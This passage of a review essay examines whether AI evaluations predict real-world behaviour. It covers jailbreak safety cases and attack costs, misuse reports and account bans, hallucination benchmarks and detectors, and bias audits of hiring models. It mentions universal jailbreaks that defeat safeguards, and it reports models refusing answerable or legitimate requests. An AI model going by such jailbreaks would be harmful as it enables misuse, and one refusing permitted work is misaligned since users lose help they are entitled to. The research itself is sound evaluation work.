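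The other inputs are much less certain. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" and admit that some of its assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious values. The model assumes a fixed number of attempts, which is doubtful because more people might try if they heard that an assistant was easy to jailbreak.

The assumption matters most when safeguards suddenly fail. Clymer and colleagues simulated the release of a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. With their example values, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a developer who responded within one month would act in time. But they assumed that the release would not lead to more attempts. They also warn that this kind of safety case is hard to make for harms that require only a few requests.

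The comparison with having no assistant also leaves out other companies' models. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search would cost an attacker with their tools an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A person refused by one assistant could use another, so good safeguards on one model may prevent less damage than the calculation implies.

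### Transfer to real attacks

There is good evidence that these failures also occur in real use. The 54 jailbreaks in the public chats came from people using a chatbot, not from researchers, and they worked on at least one model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and others who used Claude models for operations such as hacking and fraud. Some of them may not have needed a jailbreak. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new and notes that they "aren't typical misuse", so they aren't evidence of how common such misuse is.

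Rankings are less reliable, partly because a grader may make different mistakes with different models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which two models each give harmful answers to half of the requests, and the grader is right 80% of the time for both. Their measured attack success rates are still 60% and 46%, because the grader tends to mark harmless answers as harmful for the first model and harmful answers as harmless for the second.

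Errors of that size could not easily explain why Timm and colleagues found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two models and none for the other two. Their random and expert searches also largely agreed about where Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were weakest, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of success rates across the ten combinations of model and area. But the two tests were similar, since both searches used the same building blocks, requests and grader. In real use, the ranking would also depend on which models attackers choose, because a well-defended model that attracts most of them could give more harmful answers than a weak model that few people use.

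Attack success rates don't measure how often misuse occurs in real use, because the tester decides how many attacks to make. Companies' own figures don't establish this either. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million in an earlier Anthropic (2026) report on the previous six months. Misuse may have grown much less than that, since better detection or a larger number of users could also explain the increase. Some of the bans were for breaking the terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported region. The figures also don't include the total number of accounts, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

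Each AI company sees only what an attacker does with its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* mentions a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model. If somebody plans an operation with one company's model and carries it out with another's, neither company's logs will contain the whole attempt.

One review did have a known total of 133 million chats. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use had disabled the filters for these chats. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This kind of misuse therefore seems to have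 been very rare among the contractors, but they were paid by Anthropic's vendors to use Claude and are probably much less likely to attempt it than the attackers the filters are meant to stop.

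## Evidence from hallucination evaluations

People share jailbreaks, which are prompts that break a model's safeguards, but hardly anyone shares prompts that make a model get facts wrong. Most hallucinations happen to users who want a true answer, so the combinations of causes behind them probably change more slowly than jailbreaks do. Examples are hard to get. Researchers can collect false statements that models make in ordinary use, provoke them, or write their own, and each method gives a different mix of errors.

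### Where the errors come from

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, reviewed benchmarks for hallucination detectors, programs that judge whether a model's output contains a hallucination. They call a benchmark natural if researchers gave models an ordinary task and looked for errors afterwards, as in RAGTruth, where models answer questions, write summaries and turn data into prose. In a semi-natural benchmark, models still make the errors, but researchers arrange conditions that make errors likely. For PsiloQA, for instance, researchers withheld the passage that each question depends on. In a synthetic benchmark, researchers create the errors, as in FAVA-Bench, where they inserted factual mistakes into text. Most single-cause tests would count as semi-natural, because the tester supplies the false premise but the model writes the reply.

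Natural benchmarks contain the errors that models made on a task, in roughly the proportions in which they occurred. The mix varies by model, and rare kinds of error may hardly appear. Semi-natural benchmarks contain too many of the errors that their conditions encourage, so PsiloQA should be full of guesses made without evidence. In a synthetic benchmark, researchers choose the mix and can include equal numbers of each kind of error, but the errors may show traces of how they were made, as those inserted into agents' logs did.

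People also have to mark where the errors are, and they often disagree. Belikova and Rykov used a dataset in which several people had marked the false parts of the same answers, and compared each person's marks with everything the others had marked. The average score was 0.07 out of 1 when the boundaries had to match exactly, 0.57 when partial overlap counted, and 0.75 when a mark only had to fall inside a longer one. A detector that marked a single character in each false passage would score 1 on the last measure.

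### Short facts, long answers and invented names

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) has separate tests for different sources of hallucination. It defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or the user's input, so an answer that was true when training ended but is now out of date doesn't count. Two of the tests use Wikipedia, which most models have presumably trained on, so missing knowledge is an unlikely cause of a wrong answer.

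The first test has 5,000 short questions, such as who relieved General MacArthur in April 1951. The second has 250 prompts that need at least a paragraph, such as a request to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion. A model splits each long answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The third asks about things that don't exist, such as an animal called Penapis lusitanica, and counts any specific information about them as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues made some of these names by mixing parts of real ones. A language model writes new questions for each evaluation, so memorising old ones shouldn't help much.

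Here are some of the results for the two Wikipedia tests. The fourth column follows from the two before it.

| Model | Refused short questions | Wrong when it answered | Wrong out of all short questions | Supported claims in long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 48% | 8% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 12% | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64% | 51% | 19% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 43% | 71% |
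| Qwen2.5 14B | 16% | 78% | 66% | 53% |

The best model depends on the measure. Llama 3.1 405B was the most reliable when it answered a short question, but the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave the fewest wrong answers overall because it refused five questions in six. GPT-4o was the best at long answers. Across all 13 models in the study, the rank correlation between reliability on short questions and on long answers is about 0.62, so a buyer could easily choose the wrong model for writing articles by looking at the short-question scores.

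The two tests differ in how obscure their topics are as well as in answer length, so the change in ranking may not be due to length alone. Bang and colleagues sorted Wikipedia pages into ten levels by how central they are in the encyclopedia's network of links. The short-answer questions cover all ten levels, while the long-answer prompts leave out the five most obscure, because models would have refused too many of them. To separate length from obscurity, a tester would have to ask for both short and long answers about the same pages. A tester also can't tell from the separate scores whether the two causes strengthen each other when a prompt asks for a long article on an obscure subject.

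### Removing keywords in every combination

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) did test combinations in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, using the keywords in a question as the factors. In one example, the model must choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model picked Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that the training data links the record label more strongly with Clapton, although both men recorded for it.

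The main experiment used similar questions from a benchmark about scientists called ScientistQA, limited to those whose underlying facts the model, Llama 3.1 8B, appeared to know. It took up to six keywords from each question, including words such as "not", and blanked them out in every possible combination, which gave up to 64 versions. Blanking out a word meant replacing the model's internal representation of it with an average one and leaving the rest of the question unchanged.

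For each version, they measured how strongly the model preferred the wrong name to the right one, on a logarithmic scale. A keyword's effect is the amount by which this preference falls when the keyword is blanked out. A positive effect means that the keyword favoured the wrong name, and a negative effect means that it favoured the right one. For two keywords,

interaction = effect of blanking both − effect of blanking the first − effect of blanking the second,

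which is close to the rule that adds log-odds.

Two keywords compete if one favours the wrong name and the other favours the right name, each by more than 0.10. They show synergy if both favour the wrong name and the interaction is above 0.10, and redundancy if the interaction is below −0.10. For both labels, the interaction also has to pass the threshold when averaged over all combinations of the other keywords. Tong and colleagues applied these definitions to 4,128 pairs from 1,060 questions:

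| | Questions answered wrongly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 449 | 611 |
| Pairs that compete | 19.3% | 13.7% |
| Pairs that show redundancy | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| Pairs that show synergy | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Other pairs | 70.9% | 76.1% |
| Share of interaction involving three or more keywords | 29.9% | 28.5% |

They calculated the last row by dividing the total effect into parts due to single keywords, pairs, triples and so on, then adding up the absolute sizes of the parts. Groups of three or more keywords account for nearly 30% of the interaction, meaning everything beyond the single-keyword effects, so a tester who tried only pairs would miss a good deal of it. But this figure is a share of the interaction alone, so it doesn't show how large the interaction is compared with the keywords' separate effects.

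Only competition was clearly more common in wrong answers. Redundancy, synergy and the share involving three or more keywords were about the same whether the model was right or wrong. Competing keywords don't have to interact, since one can favour Clapton and the other Stewart while their effects simply add. So causes did interact in this experiment, but the interactions don't seem to be what separated wrong answers from right ones. The definitions are also lopsided, because a pair of keywords that both favour the right name goes into "other" however strongly they interact.

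In a follow-up, Tong and colleagues examined 91 wrong answers to questions with a strongly competing pair of keywords. When they sampled ten new answers to each unchanged question, the model gave the right name 37.9% of the time. Blanking out the keyword that favoured the wrong name raised this to 52.4%, and blanking out the one that favoured the right name lowered it to 15.4%. If the two effects were additive, blanking out both keywords would give 29.9%, fairly close to the actual 25.9%. But blanking out two random stretches of the same length gave 27.7%, so some of the fall from 37.9% may be due to damaging the question.

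They also tested one cause on its own by giving three small models extra training on invented people. Some facts appeared more often with one person than with another. As the imbalance grew, the models' later choices shifted towards the more frequent pairing, strongly in Ministral 3 and only slightly in Llama 3.2. Logs of real conversations couldn't show this, because they don't record how often each fact appeared in training.

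### Errors in real conversations

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) introduces AuthenHallu, a benchmark built from 400 real dialogues between people and 25 models. Each dialogue has two questions and two answers. Human annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers, or 31.4%. The rate reached 60% for mathematics and for questions about dates and times.

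The 31.4% figure does not estimate how often people encounter hallucinations now, because the dialogues date from April to August 2023 and the models that produced them are long out of date. Ren and colleagues also filtered an initial million dialogues down to about 25,600. They kept only English dialogues with exactly two exchanges, removed toxic ones and those with very short or very long questions, and dropped whole groups about writing stories or code, because such answers are hard to judge objectively. They then took the dialogues closest to the centre of each remaining group, which favours typical questions over odd ones.

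Ren and colleagues also define hallucination broadly. In one example, a user asks how to make amphetamines and the model describes what amphetamines are. They count this as a hallucination because the reply doesn't fit the request, although an evasive answer may contain nothing false. Of the 251 hallucinations, 85 conflict with the user's input in this way and 9 conflict with the context. The other 157, or 19.6% of all answers, conflict with known facts. Agreement between the annotators was only moderate (kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement), and one person labelled half of the dialogues alone.

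The data are more useful for studying how errors cluster. At least one answer was wrong in 163 of the 400 dialogues, and both were wrong in 88. If errors had occurred independently at the same rate, only about 39 dialogues would have had two wrong answers. One mistake may lead to another, but hard topics and weak models would produce the same pattern. Either way, squaring the error rate for single answers would badly underestimate how many users get two wrong answers in a row.

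Ren and colleagues also tested how well six language models could detect the hallucinations. The best, Qwen3-32B, caught 65% of them, and 63% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations. By these figures, it flagged about 32% of all answers, which is almost exactly the true share because it had about as many false alarms as misses. The same estimate would be 42% using Gemma 3 27B's flags and 14% using Mistral 7B's. A grader can therefore get the overall rate right while mislabelling many individual answers, and without the human labels nobody would know which grader's rate was accurate.

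### Injected errors and a bank's chatbot

Few researchers have compared synthetic errors with natural ones on the same task. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) did so in *K-FinHallu*, for chatbots in Korean financial services that answer questions using retrieved documents. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash insert errors into correct dialogues. The resulting set has 404 dialogues with one error each and 404 with none.

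They then had the same two models answer the questions in the 404 sound dialogues freely. Another model judged 282 of the 808 answers, or 34.9%, to be hallucinations. Human assessors flagged 960 of a deployed chatbot's 2,265 answers as faulty in some way. Experts inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed hallucinations in 224. If the other flagged answers had hallucinations at the same rate, about 21.9% of all the chatbot's answers were flagged and contained a hallucination.

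The kinds of hallucination differed a great deal:

| Kind of hallucination | GPT-4o, answering freely | Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering freely | Deployed chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the documents or dialogue | 4% | 15% | 20% |
| Adds unsupported claims | 2% | 13% | 37% |
| Misses the point of the question | 0.5% | 3% | 9% |
| Refuses although the answer is available | 87% | 4% | 5% |
| Answers although the evidence is missing | 7% | 65% | 29% |
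| Number of hallucinations | 214 | 68 | 224 |

All five kinds of failure occurred in each column, so the kinds in the benchmark are real. Their proportions in the benchmark don't carry over to real use, but there was no single natural mix for Cho and colleagues to copy. They describe their benchmark as a controlled stress test, which seems the right way to use it.

Most people would not call an unnecessary refusal a hallucination. Excluding such refusals lowers the hallucination rate for freely written answers from 34.9% to 11.5%, and the deployed chatbot's rate from 21.9% to about 20.8%. Free generation therefore has a higher rate than deployment only if refusals count as hallucinations.

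The injected errors also depended on which model wrote them. When GPT-4o made an answer miss the point, the answer tended to go off topic, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used related information from the same document that didn't answer the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 93% of GPT-4o's versions and 68% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Some of the injected errors may also be rare in practice. Cho and colleagues created some contradictions by changing a modifier, but only 1 of the 224 hallucinations from the deployed chatbot was of that type.

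Cho and colleagues put exactly one error in each altered dialogue, and they acknowledge that their benchmark therefore can't show how errors compound. This matters because a chatbot that misstates an interest rate in its second answer may use the same wrong rate to calculate a repayment in its fifth.

### Detectors trained on one kind of error

A detector trained on synthetic errors is useful only if it also finds real ones. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this on reviews of scientific papers. They had a language model insert false claims, such as a wrong number or a made-up comparison, into reviews from the machine-learning conference ICLR, and trained detectors on the results. For the test, two experts read 1,161 real reviews from another conference, NeurIPS, alongside the papers and found false claims in 20 of the reviews.

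| Detector | Faulty reviews found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on synthetic errors | 20 of 20 | 252 of 1,141 (22.1%) | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, without that training | 19 of 20 | 337 of 1,141 (29.5%) | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 of 20 | 376 of 1,141 (33.0%) | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 of 20 | 3 of 1,141 (0.3%) | 85% |

The trained detector flagged 272 reviews, of which 20 were faulty, so its precision (the share of flagged reviews that are faulty) was 7.4%. A user would have to check about 14 reviews to find each faulty one. That may be acceptable for a first screening, since the detector rules out three quarters of the reviews. Claude Opus 4.7, which had no training on these errors, missed three faulty reviews but raised only three false alarms.

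The trained detector had a precision of 87% on synthetic NeurIPS reviews and 7.4% on real ones. As with jailbreak detectors, most of the difference is due to how rare errors are in real data. About half of the synthetic reviews contained an error, compared with 1.7% of the real ones. On the synthetic set, the detector found 85% of the faulty reviews and wrongly flagged about 13% of the sound ones. With the same rates on the real reviews, its precision would have been only about 10%.

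In a separate check, Lin and colleagues inspected 200 passages that their detector had flagged in a larger collection of real reviews, and confirmed 11 errors, or 5.5%. Some false alarms occurred because the detector flagged exaggerated claims that reviewers had accurately repeated from the papers.

Finding all 20 faulty reviews is encouraging, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 83%. The real errors were mistakes in human-written reviews, such as giving a threshold of 0.5 when the paper used 0.2. Lin and colleagues therefore showed that training on model-written errors can help find errors in human writing, but this doesn't establish that it helps find a chatbot's own hallucinations.

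Other detectors have done much worse on unfamiliar data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines detectors that use a model's internal activations. It mostly reports AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random hallucinated answer higher than a random sound one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On RAGTruth answers from Llama 2 7B, a leading detector called ReDeEP scored 0.73.

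Dubanowska and colleagues compared ReDeEP with a rule that ignores the answer and predicts a hallucination whenever the task is to turn data into prose. The rule scored 0.71 because the model hallucinated in 86% of those tasks and in about half of the others. The prompts for the data tasks are also in JSON, and a simple classifier could identify them perfectly from the model's activations. A detector can therefore do well by recognising the format. On the data tasks alone, ReDeEP scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

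The five detection methods that Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned on RAGTruth scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on another set of questions, SQuAD. RAGTruth contains natural model errors, but this did not prevent the low scores. JSON and hallucinations occurred together in the data, just as hurry and strict formats might in a company's logs, and the detectors seem to have learned to detect JSON instead of hallucinations. Reporting results separately for each task, as RAGTruth does, would have exposed the problem.

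These results don't really contradict those of Lin and colleagues, whose detector read the text of reviews and had the same task in training and testing. Tong and colleagues also trained a detector, based on how a model's preferences change when keywords are removed. After training on questions about scientists, it scored 0.93 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, but the format was still a choice between two names. Detectors may generalize to new topics or new authors much more easily than to new kinds of task, though three studies are limited evidence.

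### Developers' own figures

AI companies can measure factual errors on what people really ask. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* is a chart of error rates for four models that could search the web:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
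| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Even within the chart, the ranking depends on whether failures are counted by claim or by answer. o3 does slightly better than GPT-4o by claim and slightly worse by answer. This may be partly because o3 made more claims per answer, which gave it more chances to get something badly wrong.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about isolated facts. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini almost never declined, and answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. o4-mini was therefore slightly more accurate, but its error rate was nearly three times as high.

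OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3 and gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini. The newer model has the lower error rate in both the production chart and SimpleQA, but the older model has the higher accuracy on SimpleQA. The agreement on error rate is only weak evidence that rankings transfer, since the two comparisons involve different models. A proper check would need production and SimpleQA scores for the same models, and preferably for more than two.

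Error rates on HalluLens don't transfer to production traffic. GPT-4o got 43% of the short HalluLens questions wrong, but 12.9% of its claims in production were incorrect. Bang and colleagues deliberately included obscure topics in HalluLens, and ChatGPT could look things up in production. A user who asks about an obscure topic with browsing switched off may well get wrong answers at a higher rate than the production figure.

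Newer figures are hard to compare with these. According to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%*, OpenAI tested three models on thousands of prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5 Thinking made at least one major error in 7.3% of its answers, GPT-5.1 Thinking in 8.8% and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 5.8%. GPT-5.2's rate is about a third lower than GPT-5.1's, but only about a fifth lower than GPT-5's.

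The figures for GPT-5 Thinking also differ from those in the earlier chart. Its share of incorrect claims is 1.1% instead of 4.5%, but its share of answers with a major error is 7.3% instead of 4.8%. A simple improvement in the model would not move the two measures in opposite directions, so the prompts, the grader or the definition of a major error had probably changed. Anyone tracking progress should therefore compare models within one of these reports, not across them. Forecasts of how often a new model will invent facts, like those Williams and colleagues made before release, also need the same grader as their later checks.

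A benchmark with "production" in its name may not reflect ordinary use either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports results on "Production Benchmarks", which test for disallowed content, not factual errors. OpenAI took the conversations from real use but chose difficult cases that its models were not yet handling well. In Belikova and Rykov's terms, the benchmark is semi-natural, much like a set of real questions chosen because they tend to cause hallucinations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* says the benchmark's error rates are not representative of average traffic.

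## Evidence from bias evaluations

A grader can often check a factual claim on its own but usually has to compare answers to detect bias. If a model gives a Black applicant's résumé 6 out of 10, nobody can tell whether race affected the score without knowing how the same résumé would have scored under another name. Logs don't contain that second score, since real people apply under one name. Researchers therefore write minimal pairs that differ only in a name, a pronoun or a word for a group.

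Economists used this method on employers long before anyone tried it on language models. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with names that suggested different races, and callback rates differed substantially. Models are easier to test because a tester can submit the same résumé hundreds of times.

### What a name changes

Changing only a name can change several causes at once, because a name can suggest class, age or where someone's family comes from. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, measured how strongly eight models connect Chilean surnames with class. Knowing only the surname, each model divided 100 points among levels of university prestige and types of secondary school. Surnames typical of Santiago's elite got 6 to 62 more points for high status than common surnames. Elite surnames are also rare,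 so Abdullah X added rare surnames with no link to class. All eight models gave these fewer high-status points than the elite surnames.

The models then scored applications for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for the surname. In five models, the difference in scores between elite and common surnames was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The results for the other three were imprecise or borderline. So the models strongly associated surnames with class, but these associations mostly didn't affect their scores, at least when the applications contained plenty of other evidence. The associations might affect the results of a different task, and a tester who compared two names could then mistake an effect of class for one of race.

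Having any name at all can also change a score. Qwen 3.7 Max scored applications 2.7 to 5.8 points lower with a surname than without one, whichever group the surname came from. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one Gemini model marked down an underqualified résumé when it had a Black, Hispanic or white name, while a Claude model marked up two better résumés for all three groups. A tester who compared only Black names with a nameless résumé could easily have reported racial bias in either model.

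Models also choose some individual names more often than others. In *Fragile preferences*, Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, although the researchers had picked names that avoid cues about race and ethnicity. Using many names for each group averages out these differences, but it doesn't remove the effect of anything that most names in a group share, such as an association with lower incomes.

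### Early benchmarks and their faults

Around 2020, researchers built large benchmarks from pairs of sentences, usually one that fits a stereotype and one that doesn't. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined four of them. They drew up a list of faults and checked about 100 items from each benchmark against it:

| Benchmark | Items with no listed fault | Items with no fault, or only basic errors |
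|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, choosing a word | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, items needing world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| WinoBias, items solvable by grammar | 38% | 48% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

Basic errors include misspellings and changing more than one attribute at once. One pair contrasts an Asian, nerdy man with a white, outgoing woman, so it changes race, gender and personality together. The other faults are harder to repair. One pair concerns whether a racehorse is Scottish or American, which has little to do with harmful stereotypes. Another uses the names "Julius" and "Tom" to represent different races, and Blodgett and colleagues point out that nobody had tested whether such names reliably indicate race.

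A single typo was enough to make an item count as faulty, so the first column overstates the problem. But the results in the second column aren't much better. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which crowdworkers wrote, did far worse than the two benchmarks that researchers wrote themselves.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether bias in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, predicts bias in the systems that use them. They measured bias in the embeddings with WEAT, an intrinsic measure that checks, for instance, whether the numbers for "she" are closer to those for some occupations than the numbers for "he" are. They then compared WEAT scores with bias in two tasks, working out whom a pronoun refers to and detecting hate speech. The measures were positively correlated only in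 very restricted settings, and many of the correlations were negative or absent.

Part of the mismatch arose because the intrinsic and applied tests measured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the applied tests. The correlations were then moderate to high for pronouns, but still low or absent for hate speech. Even for pronouns, when the WEAT score was zero, a gap of about 0.1 remained in the F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1. A test can therefore fail to predict behaviour simply because it measures the wrong bias, and this part of the problem can be fixed.

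### One word and a whole story

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, asked whether a standard test of gender bias predicts bias in longer texts. The test gives a model a phrase such as "accountant is" and measures how likely the next word is to be male, like "he", or female, like "her". They used 20 occupations held mostly by women and 20 held mostly by men.

For each occupation, let m and f be the probabilities of a male and a female word, scaled so that they add up to 1. Let s be the probability of the gender that holds most of the jobs, and a the probability of the other. The three metrics are averages over all the occupations:

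neutrality = average of |m − f|

skew = average of (m − f)

stereotype = average of (s − a)

Two invented models with two occupations show how differently these can behave:

| | Chance that a nurse is male | Chance that a carpenter is male | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Second model | 80% | 80% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The first model follows stereotypes without favouring either gender overall, and the second makes everyone male. The neutrality metric doesn't distinguish between them, and each of the other metrics gives one of them a perfect score.

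The longer tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the occupation, a short description of an imaginary user of a product, and a simple paragraph for English learners. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per task and occupation. Lum and colleagues dropped texts with no gendered pronouns, counted a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and used the share of male texts in place of m.

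They tested three sizes of Llama 2, four sizes of Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B. The last two didn't provide the probabilities that the standard test needs, so only seven models could be compared on both. The rank correlations between the standard test and the longer tasks were:

| Task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User descriptions | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
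| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Of the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one scored best on every metric of the standard test. It was the least biased in three of the nine combinations of task and metric, the number expected from choosing at random. Among all seven models, the one that scored best on the standard test was never the least biased, whereas a random choice would be right in one or two of the nine combinations.

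These results are weaker than they look. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so a fairly useful test could easily have missed that threshold. Random picks would miss the right model in all nine combinations about 25% of the time if the combinations were independent, which they aren't. The seven models are also old now and come from only two families. The study is a good reason to check the standard test before relying on it, but it can't show that the test is useless.

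It is also doubtful whether the short and long outputs measure the same thing. "Accountant is his" is unnatural English, so the standard test may be comparing the probabilities of two very unlikely continuations. Scaling the probabilities to add up to 1 hides how small they are. In a story, the model chooses a gender early on and then has to be consistent. When Lum and colleagues tried ten wordings of each prompt on the Llama 2 models, changing the wording affected scores more on the standard test than on any of the longer tasks.

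But the longer tasks didn't predict one another either. Their average correlations were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18, even with all nine models. Chance variation between texts probably doesn't explain the low correlations, because with 30 texts for each of 40 occupations, the margin of error for skew is at most about 0.06. Bias may depend on the task, in which case a more realistic test helps only if it resembles the use that matters. The researchers also wrote the prompts for all three tasks, so the tasks aren't samples of real use.

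### Hiring prompts with realistic details

Researchers study bias in hiring partly because companies already use models to screen applicants. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took real IT résumés, changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt told the model to avoid bias, using one of four instructions: a short legal reminder, a longer warning about the law, a request to check for hidden assumptions, or a detailed set of principles for fair hiring.

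With simple prompts, the models treated the groups nearly equally. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. Averaged over the four instructions, Mistral Small 24B's preference for Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when the company was Meta. The largest average gap was 12 points, and the gap reached 15 with particular instructions. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

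The name and the company details interacted, since the names made little difference without the details. A tester who used only the simple prompt would have judged all of these models unbiased. Changing the response format so that the three commercial models had to reason before answering removed the bias with Meta's details, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone in that test and so couldn't show much of a gap, so Karvonen and Marks replaced it with an older model.

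The evaluation didn't cover every combination of details, so it is hard to say which one caused the bias. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description, an obvious possible cause, made little difference. The models' explanations didn't reveal the cause either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

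Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from inside the open models. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. They averaged these over texts about Black and about white people, and took the difference, after rescaling, as the direction that represents race. They did the same for gender. For each direction, they then replaced the activations v with

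v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where u is the direction, with length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about one group average 2 along the direction and texts about the other average 6, every text now gets 4. The rest of v stays as it was.

This usually cut the gap to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5, even though the directions came from invented scenarios rather than résumés. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell by between 0.1 points (Mistral Small) and 3.7 points (Gemma-3 12B). The method needs access to a model's internals, so an employer who rents a commercial model can't use it.

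Editing the race direction also worked when the résumé had no name but mentioned a college. Some models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Colleges also differ in prestige and region, but the edit removed most of the gap. Karvonen and Marks regard this result as their best evidence that race was the cause. This is a clever way to find out what a cue signals, but it isn't conclusive, because they found the direction partly by comparing names, and it may have captured some class along with race.

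### Instructions and missing names

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested two remedies that don't need access to a model's internals. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female first names, always with the surname Sato. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Because Japanese women's names tend to be shorter than men's, the researchers adjusted for name length.

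Telling the models to ignore names and gender reduced the gap by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. The estimated effect fell in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but rose in Llama 3.3. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one instruction, so another might work better. Their result fits what Karvonen and Marks found in their longer prompts.

Replacing the names with a placeholder reduced the gap from 0.139 points to almost nothing in four of the models. (GPT-4o was excluded because it refused 42% of these requests.) The male and female versions of each résumé differed only in the name, so replacing it made them identical and almost guaranteed this result. The result is therefore not a strong argument for removing names. Any remaining gap had to come from noise in the scoring, which gave identical prompts different scores 17% of the time.

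The test confirms that nothing else in the prompt produced the gap. It can't show how well removing names would work on real job applications, where a women's college or a sports team can reveal the same information. The college results from Karvonen and Marks suggest that models would use such clues. Isolating the cause therefore made removing names look more effective than it may be in practice.

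### Race and gender together

Most audits change one identity at a time, which can miss how a model treats people with two. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, crossed race with gender. They created about 361,000 résumés with random qualifications and had models score them out of 100. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores differed from those of white men as follows:

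| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | −0.303 |
| Women | +0.223 | +0.379 |

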